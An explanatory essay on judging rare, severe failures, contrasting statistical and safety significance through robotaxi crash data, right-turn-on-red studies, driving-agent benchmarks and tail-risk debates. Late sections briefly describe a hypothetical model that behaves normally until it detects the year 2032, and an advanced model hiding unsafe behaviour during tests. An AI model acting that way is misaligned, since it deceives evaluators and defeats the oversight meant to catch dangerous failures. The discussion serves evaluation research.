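# Statistical Significance and Safety Significance: How to Evaluate Rare, Severe Failures

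## Background: averages, significance tests and rare failures

A test result has statistical significance if the data would be improbable, by a threshold set in advance, if a stated assumption such as "no difference" were true. It has safety significance if it matters enough for safety to change a decision to deploy, restrict, repair or withdraw a system. Results most often meet one standard but not the other when failures are rare and severe.

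Suppose a company tests new driving software over 200,000 miles of city streets. The software beats human drivers on the company's main score, an average over thousands of trips, because it brakes more gently and holds its lane more exactly. It also hits one pedestrian. Human drivers on the same streets hit one pedestrian per million miles (all figures here are invented), so the company should have expected 0.2 collisions at their rate, a fifth of what it had. A statistician runs a standard test and finds no significant difference in pedestrian collisions, because a driver of ordinary safety could well hit one pedestrian in that distance. That finding is correct, but it doesn't settle what the company should do with the cars.

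### Means, rates, exposure and severity

A mean is a total divided by the number of cases. Trips of 10, 20 and 60 minutes have a mean of 30 minutes, though none of them took 30 minutes. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. Exposure is usually measured in miles for cars and may be measured in prompts (user requests) for a chatbot. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The human rate is the benchmark rate here, meaning the failure rate of the alternative.

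A rate is a mean. If we record 1 for each trip with a collision and 0 for each trip without one, the mean of those values is the collision rate per trip. Two collisions in 10,000 trips give a rate of 0.0002. Anyone who objects to "averages" therefore has to say which average they mean. The imaginary software's mean comfort score went up, and so did its pedestrian collision rate, which is also a mean.

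Calculating a crash rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems and human drivers without using mileage, and acknowledges that this comparison cannot show rates. A robotaxi can have a higher share of crashes involving pedestrians than a human driver but a lower rate of them. Suppose pedestrians are involved in 10% of the robotaxi's crashes and 5% of the human driver's. If the robotaxi crashes once per million miles and the human driver four times, the robotaxi has 0.1 pedestrian crashes per million miles and the human driver has 0.2.

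Severity is how much harm a failure does, regardless of how often it happens. A column of zeros and ones doesn't record severity, since a scraped bumper and a death both count as 1. One remedy is to keep a separate rate for each grade of harm. Waymo publishes such figures for about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with what human drivers would have had over the same distance, it reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (357 fewer) and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). The drawback is that there are fewer events to count at the more severe grades. Waymo's figures imply about 78 airbag-deployment crashes against an expected 435 or so, and about three crashes with a serious injury or worse against an expected 58.

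### The binomial and Poisson models

Two equally safe cars will not have the same number of collisions, and to judge a count an analyst needs a model of how far counts vary by chance. The binomial model covers a fixed number of trials, n, each with the same probability of failure, p, and each independent of the rest. The probability of exactly k failures is then

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

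A fair coin flipped 100 times gives between 40 and 60 heads about 95% of the time, and exactly 50 heads less than 10% of the time (Reinhart, *Statistics Done Wrong*, 2015).

Miles do not come as separate trials. One can, however, cut a road into stretches so short that no stretch could hold two collisions. The number of trials becomes enormous, the probability of failure in each becomes tiny, and the binomial formula approaches a simpler one, the Poisson model. It needs only the expected count, μ, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure:

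probability of k failures = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718. For the company's 200,000 miles at the human rate, μ is 0.2. The formula gives an 82% chance of no collision, 16% for exactly one and just under 2% for two or more.

A Poisson count with mean μ has a standard deviation of √μ, which is much of the reason rare failures are hard to evaluate. When 400 crashes are expected, chance typically moves the count by about 20, or 5%, compared with about two, or 50%, when four are expected.

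Both models assume that failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant, but neither is true of real systems. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so one odd road layout may cause several of them to fail in the same week. Failures then cluster, and counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. The rate also differs between a dry afternoon and a wet night, and a software update can change it. Chatbot evaluations also lack independence when a thousand test prompts are near copies of one another, and the answers may then provide little more information than a single answer would.

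### The null hypothesis, the p-value, the confidence interval and power

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no difference. In the example, it is that the software hits pedestrians at the human rate. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. In the company's case, p is the probability of one or more collisions when the model predicts 0.2, which is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is 0.05 or less.

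That 0.18 is not the probability that the software is as safe as a human driver, because the calculation assumes from the start that the null hypothesis is true (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). It also assumes that the rest of the model is correct, so a tiny p-value shows that something in the model is wrong but not what. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) recounts the trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. Fifty-seven patients had cardiac arrests while she was the primary nurse on duty, and no other nurse had more than five over a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that chance would produce so many about once in 100 trillion times. The judge acquitted her because the figure placed her at the scene but did not connect her to any act. Some other factor that varied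 with her shifts could have raised the death rate.

To construct a 95% confidence interval, an analyst tests every possible size of difference and keeps those that the data do not contradict at the 0.05 level. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Lecture slides from a University of Toronto transport institute, UTTRI (2018), compare two evaluations of New York's slow zones, where the city cut the speed limit to 20 miles per hour. The evaluations reached different conclusions from similar estimates. One estimated a 6% fall in casualties, with an interval from an 11% rise to a 23% fall, and reported no significant effect. The other estimated a 9% fall, with an interval from a 1% fall to a 17% fall, and described the zones as effective.

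Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Reinhart gives the example of a crooked coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A test with 100 flips detects the bias about half the time, and one with 1,000 flips almost always does. The driving company's test would need at least two pedestrian collisions in 200,000 miles to reach a p-value below 0.05. It would therefore detect software twice as dangerous as human drivers only 6% of the time, and software five times as dangerous only 26% of the time. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, though a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that mattered. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that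 the treatments were equally effective.

### Two kinds of significance

An analyst runs a significance test to learn whether chance could explain the data. A safety judgement is about whether the result should change a decision, which depends on how bad the failure was, what caused it, who bears the harm and what would replace the system. A result can have statistical significance without safety significance, or the reverse.

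Suppose a robotaxi brakes uncomfortably hard on 1.0% of trips with its old software and on 1.1% with the new, over a million trips each. If the two versions had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would turn up less than once in a billion comparisons. The difference is highly statistically significant, but it wouldn't justify grounding a fleet. Such a small difference reaches significance largely because the sample is so big. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two trials that observe the same difference of 3 units between treatment groups. In the trial where chance error is typically 2 units, p is 0.13. In the more precise trial, where it is typically 1 unit, p is 0.003.

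Conversely, a serious difference can fail to reach statistical significance in a small sample. In the 1970s, American states began to let drivers turn right at a red light to save fuel. A consultant for Virginia's highway department counted crashes at 20 intersections before and after the change. According to Reinhart, the total rose from 308 to 337, and the consultant correctly noted that the rise was not statistically significant. The highway commissioner then wrote to the governor that he saw "no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians", using "significant" to mean important. According to the UTTRI slides, crashes with injuries rose from 43 to 60. Under the Poisson model, that 40% rise has a p-value of about 0.1 and a 95% interval from 6% fewer injury crashes to slightly more than twice as many. The commissioner could have written that the change might have doubled injury crashes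 at these intersections or might have had no effect.

Other small studies also found small increases, but apparently nobody pooled them. Then Preusser, Leaf and colleagues (1981), in *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents*, examined more than 120,000 pedestrian accident records from several states and cities. After the change, collisions at traffic signals between pedestrians and right-turning vehicles rose by 43% to 107%, depending on the location, and the increase was statistically significant everywhere. That still did not settle what to do. Turns on red accounted for only 1% to 3% of all pedestrian accidents, few of the victims died, and Preusser and colleagues said the decision also had to take travel time and energy into account. According to *Right Turn on Red*, every state has permitted the turn as a general rule since 1980. Several large cities are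 now adopting or considering bans, and Smart Cities Dive reports that researchers disagree about how much those would help.

Clinical researchers keep the two questions apart by naming in advance the smallest difference that would change practice, then checking where the confidence interval lies in relation to it. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical trials, none of which reaches statistical significance. With 400 patients, the interval runs from 48% fewer bad outcomes to 18% more, so researchers have learned almost nothing. With 12,000 patients, it runs from 7% fewer to 3% more, and doctors may treat the two therapies as equivalent. Papers would usually report both results as "no significant difference". The company's pedestrian result is inconclusive in the same way as the 400-patient trial.

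Trained people often confuse the two kinds of significance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistics. In one, 35% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a significant result implies an important effect. In another, 39% of Australian students took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of those who saw confidence intervals. *Learning disability and its cure* calls the routine use of significance tests in road safety research a "self-inflicted learning disability".

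Lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario defend significance tests on the grounds that some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to ban right turns at red lights, and that a conventional threshold holds everyone to the same standard. Wasserstein and Lazar agree that practice often requires a yes or a no, but deny that a p-value alone can show which answer is right. A conventional threshold also favours systems that have been tested less. When the null hypothesis is that a system is no more dangerous than a human driver, a shorter test is less likely to detect a real danger. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but where public health is at stake, they doubt that a lack of evidence of harm justifies doing nothing.

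### Why pedestrian collisions are the standard example

Collisions with pedestrians are rare per mile. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries over 271 million miles, or one every 4.7 million, and only some of those would have involved pedestrians. A developer who tests for a few hundred thousand miles should expect to see no serious pedestrian crashes, even from a system several times as dangerous as a human driver. Collisions with pedestrians are also severe, since a person on foot has no seat belt or car body for protection, though much depends on speed. Preusser and colleagues attribute the low death toll from turns on red to slow impacts.

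The person harmed also did not choose the risk. A passenger accepts it by getting into the car and the operator earns the fare, but a pedestrian does neither and may be unable to see the danger. Many of the pedestrians in the accident reports that Preusser and colleagues read had seen the car stopped at the light and did not expect it to pull forward. Even large safety gains elsewhere do not help the person struck. Quartz (2026) reported 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers over more than 220 million miles, all on urban roads that the company had mapped beforehand. Most of the people spared by that reduction will never know it, whereas the people injured in the remaining crashes can be identified from accident reports.

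## Does averaging hide a rare failure?

An average over hundreds of trips moves very little when one of them ends badly. Critics conclude that evaluators of dangerous systems should stop relying on averages. Their argument has these steps:

1. Developers train and rank systems by average performance.
2. One failure among many successes barely changes an average.
3. Tests are usually too small to include more than a few severe failures, and many include none.
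4. With so few failures, a significance test will seldom distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one.
5. Some failures do so much harm that they should decide whether anyone uses the system.
6. An evaluator who relies on averages will therefore approve some systems that ought to fail.

Researchers accept much of this argument. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a test set of feasible size is rarely large enough to show the failures that matter. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that one failure barely changes an average, because the size of the change depends on how many points are deducted for the failure.

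### Two driving agents

Suppose two driving agents (programs that control a car) each complete 200 simulated episodes. An episode earns up to 100 points for comfort, speed and lane-keeping, and collisions do not affect the score. Agent A averages 90 points and agent B averages 92, with a standard deviation of 8 for both. B hits one pedestrian and A hits none.

To test B's lead, an analyst divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. The standard error is 8 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.8, so t = 2/0.8 = 2.5. If the agents were equally good on average, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.013), so B's lead is statistically significant.

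Analysts often use Fisher's exact test for collision counts this small. They take the total number of collisions as given and calculate how likely each split between the agents would be if both were equally dangerous. A single collision would be as likely to be A's as B's, so the two-sided p-value, which covers extreme results in both directions, is 1. If A still had no collisions, B would need six for the difference to be statistically significant. The chance that B would have all six is about 0.015, and the chance that A would have all six is the same, so p is 0.03. With five collisions, p is 0.06.

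This test has very little power. Suppose A never hits anyone and B hits a pedestrian in 1% of episodes. B would have six or more collisions in 200 episodes less than 2% of the time. Even if B hit a pedestrian in 2% of episodes, the test would detect the difference only 21% of the time.

The developer could truthfully report that B scores significantly higher and that the agents show no significant difference in pedestrian collisions. Many readers would choose B. Four separate faults can cause this kind of mistake, and critics of averages often treat them as one.

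### Averaging the wrong quantity

The comparison's most obvious fault is that the score leaves out collisions. B's 92 is a correct average of comfort, speed and lane-keeping, and it would still be 92 if B had hit a pedestrian in every episode. Running more episodes would make the average more precise but no more informative about safety.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports average displacement error, which measures how far an agent strays from the path a human driver took. An agent could stay close to that path on average and still hit someone during a brief departure from it. The paper therefore also reports a collision rate and a score that is 1 only if the agent reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

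A score can count collisions and still reward something other than good driving. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard for driving agents. Under its earlier scoring formula, an agent that kept moving risked losing more points to penalties than it could gain by finishing the route, so some entrants had their agents stop early. CARLA changed the formula because these entrants were trying to find the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving.

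### Treating unequal harms alike

Adding a plain collision rate still leaves out severity. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out that the rate does not distinguish taps in parking lots from high-energy collisions.

Weights can also differ by too little. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, an agent's score for a route is the percentage of the route it completes multiplied by a penalty factor,

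1 / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions),

where c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. One pedestrian collision therefore halves the score for that route, and so do four stop signs. A second pedestrian on the same route lowers the factor only from a half to a third. The overall score is the plain average over all routes.

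If B's collision happened on a route that would otherwise have scored 92 points, this formula would deduct 46 points from that route and 0.23 from the 200-route average. B would still lead by 1.77 points, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.03). B could hit pedestrians on eight routes and still finish narrowly ahead of A.

Bench2Drive, another simulated driving benchmark, uses similar weights. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), it multiplies a route's score by 0.50 for each pedestrian collision, 0.60 for each vehicle collision, 0.70 for each red light run and 0.70 for driving too slowly. An agent that drives too slowly and runs one red light keeps 49% of its score, while an agent whose only failure is hitting one pedestrian keeps 50%. These penalties may be adequate for ranking research prototypes in a simulator, but someone choosing a car for public roads would need very different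 ones.

### Reading low power as "no difference"

The p-value of 1 for the collisions does not show that the agents are equally safe. An analyst who began by treating every collision frequency as equally plausible would now give odds of about three to one that B hits pedestrians more often than A. Those odds are well short of proof, but they are some evidence that B is more dangerous.

Medical researchers make the same mistake with side effects. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* found that 47% of the trials it reviewed gave p-values for yes-or-no side-effect outcomes, although they lacked the power for such tests. In one trial of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, 14 patients on the drug and 19 on a placebo had at least one adverse event. The investigators reported "no significant increase", but with 171 patients, the test had only a 13%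 chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw. The 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from 17 percentage points fewer patients with adverse events to nearly 7 points more.

*Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* advises researchers to look at the upper end of the confidence interval, which is the largest harm compatible with the data. It adds that an 8% rise in diabetes risk among people taking statins could matter for public health whether or not it is statistically significant. The US Supreme Court similarly ruled 9–0 that a drug company's failure to disclose reports of adverse events can be securities fraud even if the number of reports is not statistically significant (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, 2011).

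Pooling small studies can partly make up for low power. After Virginia's inconclusive count of crashes at 20 intersections, other researchers compared the number of crashes under right turn on red with the number expected without it. The UTTRI slides list four of these comparisons: 24 crashes against an expected 19, 313 against 287, 92 against 74, and 87 against 81. The total is 516 crashes against an expected 461, an increase of 12%. If the expected figures were exact, an excess this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They are estimates, so the evidence is weaker than that, but crashes exceeded the expected number in all four comparisons.

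### Losses with heavy tails

A mean can also mislead when a few enormous losses account for most of the total. Heights do not behave like this, since the tallest person in a sample of a thousand hardly affects the average. Wealth does, because one billionaire can outweigh everyone else in the sample. Statisticians describe such a distribution as heavy-tailed or fat-tailed. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is

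P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. The mean is mα/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. It is 1.5 times the smallest loss when α is 3, and 11 times the smallest loss when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

Nassim Taleb, a statistician and former trader, has long argued that researchers trust sample averages far too much in such cases. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases make up four-fifths of the total. About 92% of observations from that distribution fall below its true mean. A modest sample usually misses the huge losses that determine the mean, so its average is usually too low.

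When α is between 1 and 2, collecting more data makes an average more reliable only slowly. The typical error eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of observations. Halving the error takes four times as many observations for bell-shaped data, but about 280 times as many for the 80/20 pattern, which has an α of about 1.14. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, estimates that matching the reliability of 30 bell-shaped observations would take over a billion more. His approximation is rough, and the scaling rule alone gives a number roughly in the millions, but no evaluator will observe even a million severe failures.

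This problem has little to do with agent B. A car can kill only so many people in one crash, so the harm from each collision has a fairly low limit. B's expected harm is hard to estimate because we have seen only one collision. Heavy tails matter more when one fault can affect thousands of cars, or when an AI system could cause damage with no obvious upper limit.

### The reply from expected loss

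Defenders of averages can reply that the critics have shown only that some averages are badly chosen. Expected loss is a mean, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, so it weights a rare disaster in proportion to its harm. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, evaluate driving software on this basis. They run many simulated drives and use the share that turn dangerous to estimate the probability of an accident. They argue that it is unreasonable to require a car to be safe in every scenario, because other drivers can cause crashes that no software could avoid.

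To apply the reply to A and B, an evaluator can calculate the collision penalty that would cancel B's lead. B scores 2 points more than A per episode, which adds up to 400 points over 200 episodes, but it hits one pedestrian over those episodes. If A never hits anyone, B is worse whenever the penalty for a collision exceeds 400 points. A perfect episode is worth 100 points, so B is the better choice only for someone who thinks hitting a pedestrian is no worse than losing the points from four perfect episodes.

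The frequency of 1 in 200 is uncertain, however. Its 95% interval under the binomial model runs from about 1 in 7,900 to about 1 in 36. The break-even cost is 2 points divided by the collision frequency:

| B's collision frequency | Cost per collision above which B is worse |
|---|---|
| 1 in 36 (upper end of the interval) | about 73 points |
| 1 in 200 (observed) | 400 points |
| 1 in 7,900 (lower end of the interval) | about 15,800 points |

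Even the highest of these figures equals only 158 perfect rides. Most people would consider hitting a pedestrian far worse than losing that many, so the exact weight hardly matters if A never hits anyone. But 200 episodes without a collision don't prove that it never will. By the same method, A's true collision frequency could be as high as 1.8%. If A hit pedestrians in 1% of episodes and B in 0.5%, B would be better no matter how heavily collisions were weighted. The choice therefore depends mainly on the difference between their true collision frequencies, which is unknown.

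Including the collision in the score makes this uncertainty visible. If the evaluators deduct 1,000 points for it, B's average falls from 92 to 87, and A leads by 3 points. The deduction also makes B's scores far more variable. The standard error of the difference rises from 0.8 to about 5.1, so A's lead is far from significant (t ≈ 0.6). A larger penalty would not make it significant, because the lead and its standard error would grow together, and t would approach 1 without reaching it. With the right weight, the average no longer hides the collision, but one collision is still too little evidence to show which agent has the lower expected loss.

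Precise estimates take much more testing. O'Kelly and colleagues say an evaluator needs about 1/(p × ε²) simulated drives, where p is the probability of the failure and ε is the acceptable relative error. For a failure that happens once in 200 episodes, estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes roughly 20,000 episodes.

### Ruin

The reply is less convincing when a failure would leave no chance to recover. Suppose a company can repeatedly take a gamble that has a 99% chance of increasing its wealth by 5% and a 1% chance of bankrupting it. Each round raises its expected wealth by about 4%, so after 100 rounds its expected wealth is 48 times what it started with. Yet if many companies took the same gamble 100 times, 63% would be bankrupt, and the average would come entirely from the survivors. After 500 rounds fewer than 1% would survive. An investor with shares in thousands of such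 companies might accept these odds, but the owner of just one has good reason to refuse.

A defender of expected loss can answer that wealth is the wrong measure of harm, and that bankruptcy should count for much more than the money lost. This works if people can agree on a finite value for the harm of ruin. If they insist that the harm is infinite, every option with any chance of ruin has an infinite expected loss, and a one-in-a-billion chance counts the same as a one-in-ten chance. The disagreement is then about whether any harm should be treated as infinite. A pedestrian's death is irreversible for the victim and the family, but other people's lives and journeys continue, so the ruin argument in its pure form applies to larger disasters.

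### One defect in many copies

Two fleets can have the same expected loss and very different worst days. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a given day. If the cars fail independently, the expected number of crashes is one a day, and a day with ten or more would come about once in nine million days. Suppose instead that all the cars share a software fault, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being triggered on a given day and then crashes every car. The expected number is still one a day, but on average 999 days out of 1,000 have no crashes and the other has 1,000. Expected loss reflects this difference only if the evaluator counts 1,000 simultaneous crashes as more than 1,000 times as bad as one, perhaps because hospitals could not treat all the injured.

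Rare failures also happen regularly when a model is used at large scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that when people query language models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. A failure that happens once in a billion queries would happen, on average, twice a day in a service that handles two billion queries daily. Expected loss easily accounts for this if the evaluator multiplies by the number of queries in actual use, not the number in the test.

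Copies of a system also fail together when conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, warns that failures too rare for random sampling to reveal can become much more likely when a system's inputs differ from those in its tests. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test in 2026 would give a failure rate of zero, so the evaluator would calculate expected loss with a valid formula but the wrong probability.

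### Risk shifted onto other people

Analysts calculating expected loss normally add up gains and harms regardless of who receives them. *Right Turn on Red*, the 1975 Virginia study, found that drivers who could turn on red saved an average of 14 seconds each time a red light would have held them up. It estimated that allowing the turn at most signals would bring net benefits of about $45 million over five years, including time and fuel savings. Fourteen seconds saved on each of ten million turns adds up to more than four years, which could outweigh many minor injuries in such a calculation.

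Allowing right turns on red saved time for people in cars, but many of those injured were pedestrians or cyclists. Preusser and colleagues found that after states allowed these turns, collisions between right-turning vehicles and cyclists at signals rose by 72% to 123%, and collisions with pedestrians also increased. In 67% of the pedestrian accidents that involved a turn on red, the victim came from the driver's right, typically while the driver was looking left for a gap in traffic.

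Economists might respond that the gains and harms even out over a lifetime for most people, who are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians. They don't even out for people who never drive, such as children. An evaluator can give extra weight to bystander harm and still use expected loss, or can require that no group end up worse off, however large the total benefit. The second rule departs from expected loss because it sometimes rejects the option with the best average.

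### Infinite and unstable means

Expected loss also requires a mean that exists and that an analyst can estimate. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied the death tolls of major epidemics throughout history and found a tail so heavy that the mean appeared to be infinite. The true mean must be finite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data to a scale with no upper limit, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution, and converted the result back to the original scale. They call the resulting finite average the "shadow mean" because it does not appear directly in the data.

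Other researchers dispute the evidence. Cirillo and Taleb relied partly on the mean-excess function, the average amount by which epidemics above a given size exceed it. A rising curve suggests a heavy tail. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) compares their power-law tail with a log-normal distribution, which can also produce a rising curve but has a finite mean. With few very large epidemics on record, the two are hard to tell apart, but they imply very different risks from epidemics larger than any so far.

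The dispute matters less for evaluators than it might seem. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), a later contribution to the same debate, concludes that calculating averages is pointless when they do not converge towards their theoretical values in the available data, and that analysts should then use other measures of risk. Cirillo and Taleb also consider the plain sample mean misleading here, but they try to recover a usable mean in another way.

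### Should alignment research target the tail?

Alignment research aims to ensure that highly capable AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that this research must limit the probability and size of the worst outcomes, whereas mainstream AI research improves average performance. A success rate of 99.9% might be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe for humanity. Navaie therefore treats any chance of catastrophic failure as presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise.

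To see whether researchers already work this way, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Four of them (40%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 69%) reported worst-case or adversarial results. These were the three papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, and the one on robustness. The other six, four on training models on human feedback and two on models' internal workings, did not. Navaie coded the papers alone and describes the figures as indicative only. They offer some evidence about reporting habits in a small sample, but do not show that averages led anyone to approve a dangerous system.

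The argument combines several of the faults described above. A benchmark score that leaves out catastrophic behaviour averages the wrong quantity, and an evaluator could correct it by including that behaviour at a suitable weight. Heavy tails would be a more serious objection to means, but there is little evidence that AI systems have them. Navaie cites Cirillo and Taleb for the claim that a good average can conceal rare, severe failures, but their data concern epidemics. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses when AI systems close to a critical threshold would produce heavy-tailed damage, but only theoretically.

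Navaie argues more convincingly that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test. The results would then be unrepresentative, and using the worst result in the sample instead of the average would not fix that. Navaie also acknowledges that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Navaie declines to set a comparable figure for AI because researchers lack the necessary data on past failures and cannot list all the ways a system might fail. Navaie instead asks for stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

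Evaluators who follow this advice will still use averages. A catastrophe rate is a mean, like any other failure rate. Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of tail risk, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or another stated fraction.

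## Deciding before the test which failures will count

Agents A and B were hard to compare partly because nobody had decided beforehand how much a pedestrian collision should count. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding, before seeing any results, what counts as a failure, how severe each failure is, which failures rule a system out whatever its other merits, how often other failures are acceptable, and who has to prove what.

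### Failures and severity classes

Even "crash" needs a definition. Robotaxi operators in the United States must report any contact that damages property or hurts someone, but people never tell the police about roughly 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes, according to Waymo's crash statistics page, *Safety Impact*. Comparing raw counts would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police databases leave out vehicles that took no impact. This makes the two counts comparable, but it would leave out a collision between two other cars that a robotaxi caused by swerving.

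American police grade injuries on the KABCO scale, named after its five codes. The definitions here come from *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), 4th Edition Definitions*.

| Code | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | Fatal injury | Death within 30 days of the crash |
| A | Suspected serious injury | For example a broken limb, heavy bleeding, paralysis, or unconsciousness on leaving the scene |
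| B | Suspected minor injury | Visible but slight, such as bruises and small cuts |
| C | Possible injury | Pain, limping or a claim of injury, with no visible wound |
| O | No apparent injury | No sign or report of harm |

An evaluator who counts only "serious injuries" on this scale will miss every death. FHWA's *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition*, the US highway agency's guidance to states, defines a suspected serious injury as any injury "other than fatal" that meets one of the listed conditions. If a victim in class A dies two weeks after the crash, the police should change the code to K, which lowers the serious injury count by one. Waymo avoids this by combining K and A into "serious injury or worse".

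Police officers also misjudge how severe injuries are. Linked crash and medical records from Wisconsin for 2009 to 2017 show that police overrated the severity of about two-thirds of victims' injuries. If such errors are equally common in reports of robotaxi and human-driver crashes, they may largely cancel out in a comparison, but one officer's judgement could change a count of a few serious injuries.

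Car engineers often use the severity classes in ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics. The classes run from S0, where engineers expect no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. An S class is an estimate of the injuries that a type of impact is likely to cause, whereas KABCO records the injuries people actually had. If a pedestrian is hit at high speed and walks away with bruises, the injury is a B, but the collision still belongs in a high S class.

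*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) applied these classes to 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles. Only 18 took place, and the other 29 came from simulations of what the car would have done if its human safety driver had not taken over. It put 30 contacts in S0, 17 in S1, which requires at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and none in S2 or S3. The most severe contact, a simulated crash with a car turning left across the robotaxi's path, was close to S2. Such estimates give an evaluator more information than a handful of injuries would, but they depend on the injury model, which the developer supplied in this case.

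*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities, advises caution about counting mild crashes as a substitute for severe ones, which are rarer. Minor crashes often have different causes from deadly ones, so a car that rarely scrapes a bumper may be no better at avoiding a fatal collision.

Evaluators of AI models have no reference injury, such as a broken leg, against which to set their severity scales. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts or tasks) and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. A scale from 1 to 5 doesn't show whether a 4 is twice or a thousand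 times as bad as a 2, and anyone who averages the scores is assuming an answer. For their own test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues asked experts to weight four levels of need. The experts gave levels 0 to 3 weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so level 3 counts ten times as much as level 1.

### Failures that no other gain can offset

Weights still allow many small gains to outweigh a severe failure. If a death counts as much as 10,000 bruises, a system that causes one more death but prevents 10,001 bruises scores better. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can set separate limits on some failures.

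*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" criteria, which a developer checks with fleet-wide statistics, from criteria for particular scenarios, and the developer has to meet both. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also sets two aims for the principles that ministers must write: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second if it put many more cars on the road.

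The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set limits of this kind for pedestrians. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h in plain view. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting them. Comfortable trips cannot make up for failing either requirement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further for cars that park themselves, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path.

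The EU's rules apply only where a car should be able to stop or slow down in time, so O'Kelly and colleagues' objection that no car can be safe in every scenario has little force against them. An evaluator must still decide how to treat a breach. Under a strict rule, one breach is enough to refuse approval. A milder rule sets a maximum rate for that failure, and good results elsewhere cannot raise the maximum.

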